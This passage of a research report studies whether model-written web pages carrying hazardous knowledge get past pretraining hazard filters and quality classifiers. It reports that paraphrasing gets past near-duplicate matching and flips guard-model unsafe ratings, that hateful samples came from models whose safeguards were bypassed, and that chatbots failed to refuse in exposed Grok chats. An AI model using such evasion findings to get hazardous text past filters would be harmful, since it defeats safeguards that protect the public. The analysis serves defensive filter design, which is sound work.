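A page can appear in search results without being in a crawl. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* explains that Google can list the address of a page it has never opened if another page links to it. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's robots.txt had disallowed crawling of shared Claude conversations since at least September 2025. Common Crawl obeys such rules, so it should not have collected the text during that period, even though Google displayed the links. When Search Engine Journal checked on July 27, 2026, the rule did not cover Artifacts, the documents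 and small apps that people build in Claude.

The Grok pages were probably easier to collect, because xAI had left them open to search engines. Nobody has reported how many of them Common Crawl saved. If it had saved all 370,000, they would make up about 0.1% of the roughly 375 million pages with model-written or model-edited text in a recent snapshot.

Removing a page from search results doesn't delete it. Nolan found that many of the Claude links still worked after Google stopped showing them. Even deleting a page would not affect copies already made by an archive or a crawl, so a corpus builder who uses an old snapshot gets the page as it was when it was captured.

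Most of the conversations were not about weapons. The Claude ones ranged from erotica to programming and work notes. Fortune's reporters found Grok conversations that broke xAI's terms of service, which forbid using the chatbot for "critically harming human life". Those cases show that a model can fail to refuse and that its answer can then become a public web page. The article does not report any biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons content among them.

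The number of hazardous pages depends partly on how often the model refuses. If one in 1,000 of the 370,000 Grok conversations began with a request for hazardous knowledge, and the model answered one in 20 of those requests, about 18 public pages would contain such an answer. If it answered half, there would be 185. The request and answer rates are invented for illustration, since the news reports gave neither.

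Most of the information in these conversations would probably exist without chatbots, which learn mainly from text that people have already published. A conversation can add a plain-language explanation that combines facts from several sources, though how much detail such an explanation keeps is a separate question.

### Encyclopedias written by models

Encyclopedias are weighted heavily in training data. Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 and made up 3% of its weighted training mix, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025). An encyclopedia written by a model could therefore affect training more than its page count suggests.

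The largest known example is Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Grok writes and revises the articles. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that by August 2026 the site's stated total was more than 6 million articles, and its site map listed 5.9 million pages. They found no sign that any article had changed since April 24. These counts cover all subjects, and nobody has published a breakdown showing how many articles deal with hazardous ones.

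PPC Land's *xAI launches Grokipedia with 885,279 articles as Wikipedia alternative* reports that, at launch, Grokipedia's robots.txt blocked Common Crawl's crawler and seven others that AI companies use, but allowed ordinary search engines. If xAI has kept that rule, Common Crawl should hold little or none of Grokipedia. The text could still spread through other sites that copy it. It also reaches chatbots that search the web while answering, and people may publish some of their answers. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis by the marketing-software company Ahrefs that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia.

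Much of Grokipedia's early text had a human-written counterpart. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the launch version with Wikipedia and found an average similarity of 90% for openly licensed articles and 77% for the others. Most of the knowledge on subjects that Wikipedia covers was therefore already public and in other corpora. But Grokipedia's articles were much longer, cited twice as many sources and drew more heavily on academic and government ones. Later versions appear to rely less on Wikipedia's wording, and a model that summarises scientific papers for a general reader can add technical facts that no encyclopedia editor had included. An encyclopedia normally describes what a pathogen or chemical is, its history and its effects, without giving working instructions, so most of this text is likely to be topical.

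### Commercial articles, newspapers and scientific papers

Commercial article sites are the easiest of these places for a crawler to reach, since their owners want search engines to find them. Graphite estimates that models write about half of new English articles. This is the best available count, but it covers articles on all subjects. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. The audit detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly in small local papers.

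Commercial sites usually publish model-written articles on hazardous subjects because the subjects are in the news or people search for them. An article about a disease outbreak might explain symptoms, treatment and past cases. Many of these articles exist only because a model made them cheap enough to produce for very little traffic, but the facts in them are generally already widely published. The sites have no obvious reason to publish the obscure details that a hazard filter is meant to catch.

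Scientific papers are far more technical. They are also easy to collect, because many are free to read and corpus builders often add them directly from dedicated archives. The 6% estimate for .edu pages is only a weak guide to how many papers contain model-written text. In most papers that a model helped to write, a person did the research and would have published the result anyway, so the model changed the wording but not the facts that the paper adds to a corpus. A review article that a model wrote from many papers is different, because it can gather scattered findings into a single document.

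### Research datasets, code and extremist material

Safety researchers publish collections of harmful requests, sometimes with models' answers, so that others can test their filters and train models to refuse. These answers may be hazardous more often than model-written text from any other kind of public source, because the researchers chose the requests to be harmful. However, the researchers also have reason to leave out the most dangerous answers. The answers would not exist without a model, but a model that answered from memory was mostly repeating knowledge that was already public.

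General chat logs are much bigger. WildChat contained about 3.2 million conversations when Yan and colleagues compared the available collections, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contained a million conversations with 25 models. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a larger version of WildChat released since then. Researchers usually distribute these collections as downloadable files, so a web crawler may save only the page that describes them. A developer who wants the data has to fetch it deliberately and can inspect it first. But if someone posts parts of it on an ordinary website, a crawler can collect them without the developer choosing or inspecting them.

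Public code repositories matter for hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks because anyone can read them without logging in, and AI developers deliberately collect code as valuable training data. Security specialists published attack code for testing their own systems long before chatbots existed, so some of this code would be there anyway, though models make it quicker to write. The surveys of model-written web pages don't show how much of it models wrote, because they measured prose rather than programs.

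Extremist material written with models is probably the hardest to count. Much extremist writing circulates in closed groups that a crawler can't enter, and large platforms take down what they find. Most propaganda is about ideology and grievance, so a typical item would be about violence but contain no technical knowledge. Extremists produced it before models existed, but models make it easier to write and translate. Weapons manuals would be an exception and could matter a lot even in small numbers, but no reliable figure is available for how many were written by models.

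### How could anyone count the hazardous pages?

The web surveys counted model-written pages and the journalists counted exposed conversations, but neither counted pages that contain hazardous knowledge. A census of those pages would have to use an actual crawl, because search engines show a different set.

Model-written pages on hazardous subjects are hard to count mainly because they are rare. If one page in 100,000 contained hazardous knowledge, a sample of 5.1 million pages, the size Visokay and colleagues used, would include about 51 such pages. If models wrote a quarter of those, perhaps 12 would be model-written. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% would also flag about 51,000 harmless pages. Correcting the total with a formula would not be enough, since a tiny error in the estimated false-positive rate would change the result by more than the quantity being measured. Specialists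 would have to read a random sample of the flagged pages, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many the classifier missed.

They would then need to establish which pages a model had written and whether the same facts appeared in snapshots from before 2022. Comparing the pages with those snapshots would show whether models are adding hazardous knowledge to the web or repeating what people had already put there. They would also have to work on secure systems and publish the totals but not the pages' locations, since a public list of the pages would be dangerous.

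An easier first step would be to run an existing filter on old and new snapshots and compare the results. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter flagged 0.94% of their documents as material related to weapons work, and almost all of those documents came from before chatbots were common. If such material were equally common in model-written text, roughly 3.5 million of the 375 million pages with model-written text in a recent snapshot would contain it. This estimate by analogy is probably too high, because most of the growth in model-written text has been on small sites unrelated to biology. Only a small part of the flagged material would be hazardous knowledge, since the filter was also built to catch publishable biology.

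## Would a hazard filter catch a rewritten version of a document it removed?

Suppose a hazard filter deletes a research paper from a corpus. Someone asks a chatbot to summarise the same paper and posts the summary on a blog, and a later crawl collects the post. A filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built would probably delete the summary if it kept the paper's technical vocabulary. A summary for general readers would be more likely to get through. No published study seems to have tested either case on real web pages.

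Results from deliberate attempts to get text past a filter overstate how often an ordinary summary, written to understand or share a paper, would get through. Someone trying to evade the filter can try many versions and keep the ones that pass.

### What does rewording do to text matching?

Corpus builders already compare documents to remove duplicates. Exact matching finds passages that match character for character. Near-duplicate matching splits documents into short runs of words and treats two documents as copies if they share most of those runs. Neither method identifies a document's subject. To use either method against hazardous text, a developer would have to keep the removed documents and compare every new page with them.

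A model might reword the harmless sentence "Yeast breaks down the sugar in dough and releases carbon dioxide, which makes the bread rise" as "Bread rises because yeast gives off carbon dioxide as it feeds on sugar in the dough." The two sentences mean the same thing but share no run of three words, so matching software would treat them as unrelated. A keyword list containing "yeast" and "carbon dioxide" would flag both.

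Researchers use text matching to look for test questions that have leaked into training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for finding exact strings in very large corpora, follows the standard procedure. The software takes every 50-character stretch of a question, starting at each word in turn, and calculates

η = (stretches found anywhere in the corpus) / (all stretches in the question).

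A question counts as clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% to just under 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. Fifty characters is about eight English words, and changing one word breaks every 50-character match that includes it. A thoroughly reworded question can therefore count as clean even if the corpus contains its full content.

### How far does the comparison with leaked test questions hold?

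Developers try to keep benchmark questions out of training data because a model trained on them gets an inflated score. As with hazardous knowledge, they remove known content that may reappear in different wording.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model reword benchmark questions and then tried to match the new versions to the originals. For three subjects in MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, they tested several checks on 100 matching pairs and 100 random ones. They scored each check with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that really matched) and recall (the share of matching pairs that the check flagged):

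F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Check | F1 on exact copies | F1 on reworded English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0.82 to 1 | 0 |
| Similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings | 0.94 to 1 | 0.11 to 0.99 |
| Embedding search, then a language model's judgement | 1 | 0.94 to 0.97 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar numbers. The range in the second row is wide because the results varied with both the subject and the embedding model. In some subjects even unrelated questions resemble one another, so no single similarity cut-off worked for every subject. The last check used embeddings to find the most similar training documents and then asked a strong language model whether each was a version of the question. Finding translated questions required an embedding model trained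 on several languages, so developers need to test their filters in every language in their corpus.

Training on the reworded questions still raised a model's score. Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, went from 54.8% on MMLU to 85.9% after 16 passes through the questions.

The zero in the table overstates the problem for ordinary rewriting, because the researchers' procedure rewrote a question again whenever the overlap check still caught it. Their search of existing datasets is closer to the ordinary case, because nobody had set out to hide the reworded text. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model generated, contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in the HumanEval programming test, or 12.8%. Some may not be leaks from the test, since the example that Yang and colleagues print asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, which is a standard beginner's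 exercise. Whether a text was copied matters less for hazardous knowledge, because a model that has learned a fact can write it down without copying any particular page.

The comparison is weaker for hazard filters. A developer can search for each question in a benchmark, but there is no complete list of hazardous facts to search for. A hazard filter instead classifies documents by subject, which rewording usually doesn't change.

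Some recent audits still rely on matching. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small models turn web pages into tables, tutorials, question-and-answer lists and maths problems, and released 486 billion tokens of the results. They checked for leaked test questions by counting documents that shared any ten-word run with a benchmark. They found 735 such documents per billion tokens in the rewritten text and 841 in the source text, and concluded that rewriting did not amplify leakage. The count supports the claim that rewriting added no verbatim copies, but it would also fall if the questions had survived in new words, so it is weak evidence about whether the content remained.

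### Would the blocklist still work?

Rewording should affect the blocklist of technical terms, the first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter, much less than it affects matching. A chatbot can rearrange every sentence of a virology paper, but it will usually keep the names of the viruses, proteins and laboratory methods because they have no everyday equivalents.

The study doesn't separately report how often the blocklist missed rewritten papers, but its other figures also let us estimate an upper limit. One of its test sets appears to have contained 2,444 original papers on the target subjects and 7,338 versions that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. (The paper doesn't describe the set this way, but the reported precision, recall and accuracy fit this mix.) The blocklist caught 98.02% of these documents, so it missed about 194. Even if all 194 were rewritten versions,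 its miss rate on rewritten text would be 194 / 7,338, or 2.6%.

This is probably the best evidence that a filter can catch hazardous text after a model has rewritten it, but it applies to faithful rewrites, in which the model was given the paper and produced another version of the same material. A short summary for a general reader would contain fewer listed terms, and a chatbot answering from memory might use different ones. The researchers also drew the list from a different part of the same collection of papers that supplied the test documents.

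A second test set added 1,027 target documents from the web. The number of misses stayed at about 194 because the researchers had picked these documents from pages the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist's miss rate on ordinary web pages, whether written by people or models, is therefore unknown.

Pages that lose their technical names often lose much of their technical detail too, so the pages most likely to get past the blocklist are probably less dangerous on average.

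### Does model-written text confuse the classifier?

The filter's second stage, a classifier, learns from labelled examples and can use any pattern that separates the two groups, including tone and layout as well as subject. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might partly learn to recognise the style of a paper, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that it could struggle with other kinds of text.

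Rewriting could therefore lower the score by moving the text away from the training examples. It could also raise the score, because chatbots tend to name the subject at the start, define their terms and stay on topic. The classifier scores a long document in pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores too high, so one clear paragraph on a hazardous subject can be enough to remove a page.

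More evidence on this comes from hate speech than from weapons knowledge. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate-speech detectors on 7,838 hand-labelled samples that six language models wrote about 34 identity groups. The best detector reached an F1 score of 0.864. Perspective, Google's detector, scored 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.621 on text from the newer GPT-4.

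That drop came almost entirely from false alarms. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless samples but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, probably in part because GPT-4 used profanity in more than half of its harmless samples. Judging by these figures and the overall score, Perspective still caught about 98% of the hateful GPT-4 samples. In a hazard filter, such errors would remove useful text but let little hazardous text through.

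Most of the hateful samples came from models whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed, so the samples may have been blunter than typical text. Hazardous knowledge also differs from hate speech in depending on facts rather than attitude. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with nine models in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and broadly confirmed the original findings, though they thought dataset biases had led to slight overestimates.

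Tests of guard models, classifiers that screen a chatbot's answers, are less reassuring. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased short answers with a small language model and kept the versions that the same model judged to have the same meaning. They ran six guard models on the originals and paraphrases. When a guard had confidently rated an answer unsafe, it rated at least one paraphrase safe in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. When a guard had confidently rated an answer safe, it rated a paraphrase unsafe in fewer than 1% of cases.

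The first range, 36% to 75%, describes sets of paraphrases. If each set held ten paraphrases, each with the same independent chance of changing the rating, roughly 4% to 13% of individual paraphrases would have changed it. The set size and independence are illustrative assumptions. The small model may also have softened some answers while paraphrasing them and then failed to detect the change. Several of the percentages are round numbers, which suggests that the unsafe group contained few answers.

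Guard models also separated safe from unsafe text at the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 1. O'Brien and colleagues could set a much lower threshold because they were willing to lose harmless pages. Their main two-stage filter deleted any flagged document that the classifier scored above about 0.01, so a flagged rewrite would have to score almost zero to stay in the corpus. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter deleted far fewer pages, but small changes in wording could more easily get a document past it.

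### Misses across stages and versions

A two-stage filter deletes a document only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can only add misses. If the blocklist misses a share m₁ of hazardous documents, and the classifier misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the filter's overall miss rate is

m = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂).

If the blocklist misses 2.6% and the classifier misses 4% to 13%, the overall miss rate is about 6.5% to 15%. These inputs come from very different tests, so the result is only an illustration. It does show that using a classifier to rescue harmless pages also lets more hazardous ones through. A developer worried about rewritten text therefore has a reason to prefer the strong filter, which skips the classifier.

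The problem grows when different people use different chatbots to summarize the same paper, which may happen dozens of times if the paper is popular. If 40 people publish summaries and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, two get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. In practice the misses would be correlated, because a filter that handles a subject badly in one summary will often do so in others.

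### How can a developer prepare a filter for rewritten text?

The obvious remedy is to train and test the filter on model-written text, and O'Brien and colleagues have already done some of this. Their classifier's training set contained 45,801 rewritten versions of papers on the target subjects, three times the number of originals. They kept all versions of each paper together, in either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier could not score well by recognising papers it had been trained on in another form.

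About 71% of the rewritten documents in the classifier's training set were on target subjects, compared with 21% of the original papers, so the classifier could have learned to treat the rewriting model's style as a sign of hazardous content. That would help it catch hazardous text from that model, but it might also delete harmless explanations written in the same style. Training it on equal numbers of harmless and target documents, rewritten by the same models, would remove this clue.

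A developer should also use several models to rewrite documents, and keep at least one for testing only. HateBench found large differences between detectors' scores on text from different source models, and Shen and colleagues argue that developers need to update their detectors continually. The choice of models can also go out of date. When Becker and colleagues sent the same kinds of prompts to GPT-4, it produced no hateful samples, compared with 321 in the original study. Mistral-Instruct, a small open-weight model, produced 1,253. A test set written only by a well-guarded chatbot would leave out the models most likely to write hazardous text.

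The labels need checking as well. Becker and colleagues used a language model to label their samples. When they ran it on the original study's samples, it disagreed with the human labels 13.6% of the time, usually by calling harmless text hateful. A model also labelled web pages for O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, and some of those labels are probably wrong too.

Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score, without needing more human labels. For a set of n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, training reduces the average distance from a shared target p̂:

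L = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

When the researchers used the mean score as the target, the guards became more consistent partly by rating nearly everything safe, and their accuracy on a standard safety test fell. The researchers then set the target lower when a few paraphrases had unusually high safety scores. With this target, paraphrasing changed a rating about 58% less often on average, and accuracy rose by about 2.5%.

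The gains carried over only partly to writing styles absent from training. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA Guard, the share of confidently unsafe answers with at least one changed rating fell from 58% to 37%, but the share for confidently safe answers rose from 6% to 10%. Granite Guardian, another guard model, changed in the same directions. A hazard filter that changed this way would miss fewer hazardous pages but delete more harmless ones, which many developers would accept.

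A developer can run the whole test on a harmless subject. They could build a filter that removes pages about beekeeping, ask several models, as an ordinary user might, to summarise the removed pages, and compare the filter's miss rates on the originals and the summaries. Telling a 2% miss rate from a 4% one would take about 1,100 originals and 1,100 summaries, at 5% significance and 80% power. The developer could then retrain the filter on the summaries it missed and repeat the test with summaries from a model whose output was not used in the retraining. The test set should also include summaries that people have actually posted online, because results on artificial ones can mislead. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened when they ranked their classifiers on model-written documents.

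Developers who rewrite web pages for their own training data can avoid part of the problem by filtering the pages before rewriting them, since they built the filter for text in its original form. They would also need to filter the output, in case the rewriting model has added hazardous knowledge from its own training. Niklaus and colleagues write that they did not filter their dataset for or against any topic, so anyone who trains on it and wants to exclude hazardous knowledge has to filter the rewritten version or go back to the source pages.

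## Do quality classifiers favour explanations written by models?

A page that gets past the hazard filter must also score high enough on the quality classifier to enter a training corpus. In several studies, text that software had rewritten or generated scored higher than ordinary web text, partly because developers use language models to build the classifiers. The gains were mostly modest, and none of these studies scored the ordinary model-written pages that people put on the web.

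### How do developers build a quality classifier?

Having a large language model judge every page in a crawl would cost too much, so developers have it judge a sample and train a much smaller model to predict its scores. The best-known example comes from FineWeb, a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens that the company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and Hugging Face trained a classifier of about 110 million parameters to predict those scores.

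The developer then picks a threshold. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus made from FineWeb, a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the total. Hugging Face released this subset as FineWeb-Edu. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36%.

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in more detail for a set of French and English models. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality, using six criteria that included accuracy, clarity and depth. Their small classifier gave the same label as Llama on about 81% of 10,000 test pages and confused high with low on only about 1%. To save time, they had it process only the first 512 tokens of each page, fewer than 400 English words.

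Other developers have used the same method. Meta used Llama 2 as the judge for Llama 3's pretraining data, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic corpus for which a Qwen model scored 100,000 pages.

DCLM, the web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, uses a simpler classifier trained to separate good examples from general web text. Some of the good examples were popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people answer questions in plain language. The others came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of model-generated instructions and answers. A page that resembles a chatbot's answer should therefore score well.

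This mattered little for O'Brien and colleagues' corpus, whose pages mostly predate chatbots, but it would matter more for a 2026 snapshot.

### What happens when a model rewrites a page?

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of an encyclopedia. They told it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers that Nvidia had trained on scores from two other large models, Mixtral and Nemotron.

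| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or below to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, trained on Mixtral's scores | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nvidia, trained on Nemotron's scores | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the FineWeb-Edu classifier would reverse its decision on about 7% of documents, slightly more than the 6% given elsewhere in the paper. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the 7% may be the Mixtral figure, used by mistake, or it may also include pages that rewriting pushed below the threshold. The 6% figure is safer to use because the paper specifies which pages it counts.

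A rise of 0.3 points on a five-point scale can change the pass rate a lot, because few pages reach a score of 3. About 9% of FineWeb's tokens pass at that threshold. If 9% of pages also passed, and rewriting lifted another 6% of pages over the threshold while pushing few below it, the pass rate would rise to about 15%, an increase of two-thirds.

Some of the rewritten pages may have deserved their higher scores, because a model can make a messy page easier to learn from by reorganising it. The model may also shorten the page and state the subject sooner, which would put more of the useful content within the 512 tokens that these classifiers process.

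To check the scores, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students rate each of 100 documents, using the instructions that Hugging Face had given Llama 3.1 70B. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers concluded that much of the problem starts with the large model's labels, which the small classifier learns to copy.

Two features of the study weaken this evidence of a bias toward model-written text. The researchers chose documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller. They also reported only a single average, and if the large model overrated every page by 0.77 points, model-written pages would gain no advantage.

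The researchers also tested the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subjects. Rewriting raised the average score in every subject, but science pages scored among the highest even before rewriting. So for hazardous knowledge, the subject may matter more than who wrote the page. An explanation of microbiology would probably score higher than a roofing company's home page, whether a person or a model wrote it.

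### Questions with worked answers

Godey and colleagues tested whether classifiers give high scores to text that looks like an exam question. They hid 35 questions with their answers among 99,965 FineWeb pages. The questions came from the MMLU exam, GSM8K (school maths problems) and GPQA (very hard science questions). They ranked all 100,000 documents with each of four classifiers.

DCLM's classifier put all 25 MMLU and maths questions in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that top 5%, such questions would become about 20 times as common in the corpus. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also consistently ranked them high. Godey and colleagues' classifier did not noticeably favour them, which they attribute to its broader definition of quality.

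The questions in these benchmarks come mostly from people, so the test doesn't show a preference for model-written text. But chatbots often write in a similar form, with a direct answer followed by a short explanation, and a shared chatbot conversation also includes the question. The same bias could favour such pages.

The result for Godey and colleagues' classifier shows that developers can avoid the bias, but those who want high benchmark scores have little reason to give up a classifier that favours textbook-like explanations. In general, the classifiers that ranked exam questions highest also helped models learn most from a given amount of text. Godey and colleagues trained their main models on text chosen for its language quality, and these models wrote well but scored below most similar models on benchmarks.

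*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a pretraining corpus of questions, reasoning and answers that models wrote from the start. On the FineWeb-Edu classifier, 100 English documents from SYNTH averaged 2.23, compared with 1.49 for 100 from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. That gap is more than twice the gain from encyclopedia-style rewriting. But SYNTH's developers designed it as training material, so its subjects may account for much of the difference. A corpus made from Wikipedia had no such advantage, which suggests that an encyclopedic style alone isn't enough for a high score.

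### Does generated text survive a full pipeline?

Corpus builders also apply other rules, which can reject text that the quality classifier scored highly. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whole pipelines on the output of tools that opponents of AI built to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves readable text and code with deliberate mistakes.

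The researchers checked 164 of its code samples by hand and found at least one defect in 66.5% of them. They then ran the code through the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a code-writing model. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the faulty code, compared with 95.0% of real source files from GitHub. Of the hand-checked samples that passed, 65.2% were still defective.

The StarCoder2 pipeline applies rules about a file's form and structure. It kept nearly everything, so the result doesn't show a preference for generated code. It does suggest that quality filtering would do little to keep hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks out of code datasets, whether a person or a model wrote the code. Developers would need a separate hazard filter to keep it out.

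The researchers also studied traps that serve crawlers an endless supply of generated pages. They recreated the format of one trap's pages and filled them with text from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word according to which words usually follow the ones before it. FineWeb's rules kept 91.9% of the pages when each paragraph ended in a full stop and 16.4% without those full stops. The DCLM pipeline, which adds a learned classifier, kept none of the pages in either form.

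The experiment shows that simple rules can filter pages by their punctuation, regardless of whether the text makes sense. Text from Markov chains soon stops making sense, whereas chatbot answers are coherent, so the survival rate is weak evidence about chatbot answers. Chatbots also punctuate reliably, so a rule about missing full stops would rarely remove what they write.

Poison Fountain's text reads fluently and mostly resembles technical documentation, which makes it more like a chatbot's. DCLM's classifier, used alone, scored 42.6% of this text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave it an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages. Zhang and colleagues suggest the documentation style may explain the higher FineWeb-Edu score.

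Only 0.1% of the text passed the full pipeline, despite its high DCLM scores. A rule against pages with too many numbers and symbols removed most of the rest. The same rule removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation.

FineWeb's pipeline kept about 31% of the English pages in a raw Common Crawl sample, more than twice the 13.0% it kept of Poison Fountain's generated text. FineWeb keeps only English pages, so the 31% comes from dividing the 8.7% of all sampled pages that it kept by the 28.1% that were in English.

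Zhang and colleagues also looked for generated text in FineWeb, a published corpus. Two Common Crawl snapshots from 2025 held 36 pages from one of the traps, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. Their copy of the FineWeb pipeline had kept 3.0% of similar pages, so they would have expected about one. A single page can't confirm that rate, but it does show that generated text can get from a website into a published corpus.

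Some corpus builders also filter by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb pages, so a filter that drops unpredictable pages would favour it. Such a filter could also favour chatbot answers, which tend to use predictable wording.

### Can repetition cancel the advantage?

Models may lose some of this advantage because they repeat themselves. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human comments on YouTube videos from 2018 and 2019 with comments on the same videos by 35 language models. In some versions, one model wrote all the comments on a video. In others, several models wrote them, with or without instructions on each comment's topic or attitude.

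Tripto and colleagues combined comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens, then removed duplicates, documents with very similar meanings, and text that failed readability and perplexity tests. The human comments and those from several models with varied instructions were kept most often. The researchers concluded that diversity helps text pass these filters.

On the remaining documents, a classifier for educational value gave human and model-written comments similar, generally low scores. A second classifier, for overall quality, put most of the model-written documents in its middle tier and spread the human ones more widely. Neither result suggests that quality classifiers favour everything a model writes.

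Comments are a poor proxy for explanations, because very few are educational enough for a classifier such as FineWeb-Edu's to keep. The finding about repetition may carry over to explanations better. If thousands of people post similar chatbot answers to the same question, a corpus builder who removes near-duplicates will keep fewer of them, although thoroughly reworded answers would remain.

### What would this do to an ordinary crawl?

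The pages in these tests differ from most model-written pages on the web. In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) found that websites with mostly model-written text sold goods and services more often than other sites and were less often personal or organisational. Visokay and colleagues found that most model-written pages are on sites with few links from elsewhere. The classifiers described here process only text, so having few links would not directly lower a page's score, but a sales page would probably score low because of its subject.

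Model-written pages could therefore score lower than human pages on average, even if a model-written explanation scores higher than a human explanation of the same thing. The effect on the whole corpus depends on which difference is larger. Let s be the share of pages with model-written text before filtering, and r their pass rate divided by the pass rate of other pages. After filtering, their share is

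s′ = s × r / (s × r + 1 − s).

For the August 2026 snapshot, s is about 24%. If r is 1.7, as the rewriting experiment suggests, the share rises to about 35%. If r is 3.8, as for Poison Fountain's text under DCLM's classifier alone, it rises to about 55%. If sales pages dominate and r is 0.5, the share falls to about 14%. Nobody has measured r for ordinary web pages, so all three results are illustrations.

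A quality classifier only removes pages, but a developer who needs a fixed number of tokens may replace them with other pages that score well, perhaps from other snapshots. Some developers, including Godey and colleagues, also use quality scores to decide how often to use a document in training. In both cases, high-scoring explanations of hazardous subjects could make up a larger share of the training text than of the crawl.

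Hazard blocklists and quality classifiers may both handle plain-language explanations worst. These explanations use fewer of the technical terms on a blocklist, and quality classifiers may favour them. DCLM's good examples included posts from a forum for simple explanations, and FineWeb-Edu's scoring criteria included usefulness for teaching schoolchildren.

Multiplying the average pass rates of the two filters can understate how much hazardous text gets through both. In an invented example, half the hazardous pages are technical and half are plain explanations. The hazard filter misses 2% of the technical pages and 10% of the plain ones, while the quality classifier keeps 10% of the technical pages and 30% of the plain ones. Multiplying the averages, 6% and 20%, gives a leak of 1.2% of all the hazardous pages. Calculating each group separately gives 0.2% and 3%, or 1.6% overall, so the simple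 calculation understates the leak by a quarter. However, the plain explanations would probably contain less usable detail.

### How could someone test this directly?

Researchers could test this directly by scoring ordinary pages on a harmless technical subject, such as geology, from a recent web snapshot. They could then separate model-written pages from human ones with a detector, match the two groups by length and type of site, and compare their pass rates at the thresholds that developers use. Distinguishing pass rates of 9% and 12% would take about 1,600 pages in each group, at 5% significance and 80% power.

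The detector could bias the result by wrongly flagging polished human writing as model-written. If the quality classifier also gives polished writing a high score, model-written pages will seem to do better than they really do. People wrote nearly all pages from before 2022, so scoring the ones the detector flags would show how large this effect is.

Researchers should also run the rest of the pipeline on the same pages, since Zhang and colleagues found that other rules can remove almost everything a classifier scores highly. They could repeat the test with several classifiers, because the results for DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Godey and colleagues' classifier differed so much. The test would need few resources. The FineWeb-Edu classifier is public, and scoring a million pages would take less than a minute at the speed Godey and colleagues reported for their own classifier on 32 graphics processors.

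## Does model-written text carry rare technical detail, or lose it?

A page that passes both the hazard filter and the quality classifier matters only if it contains something the developer wanted to remove. Much hazardous knowledge is probably rare, appearing in very few documents on the web. Language models often omit rare facts or get them wrong when writing from memory, but they can restate them from a supplied document. The amount of rare detail in a model-written page therefore depends heavily on how its publisher used the model.

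### How well do models remember rare facts?

Strong models now give much the same correct answers to common questions, so researchers test them on obscure ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes a search for obscure facts in text that corpus builders normally discard.

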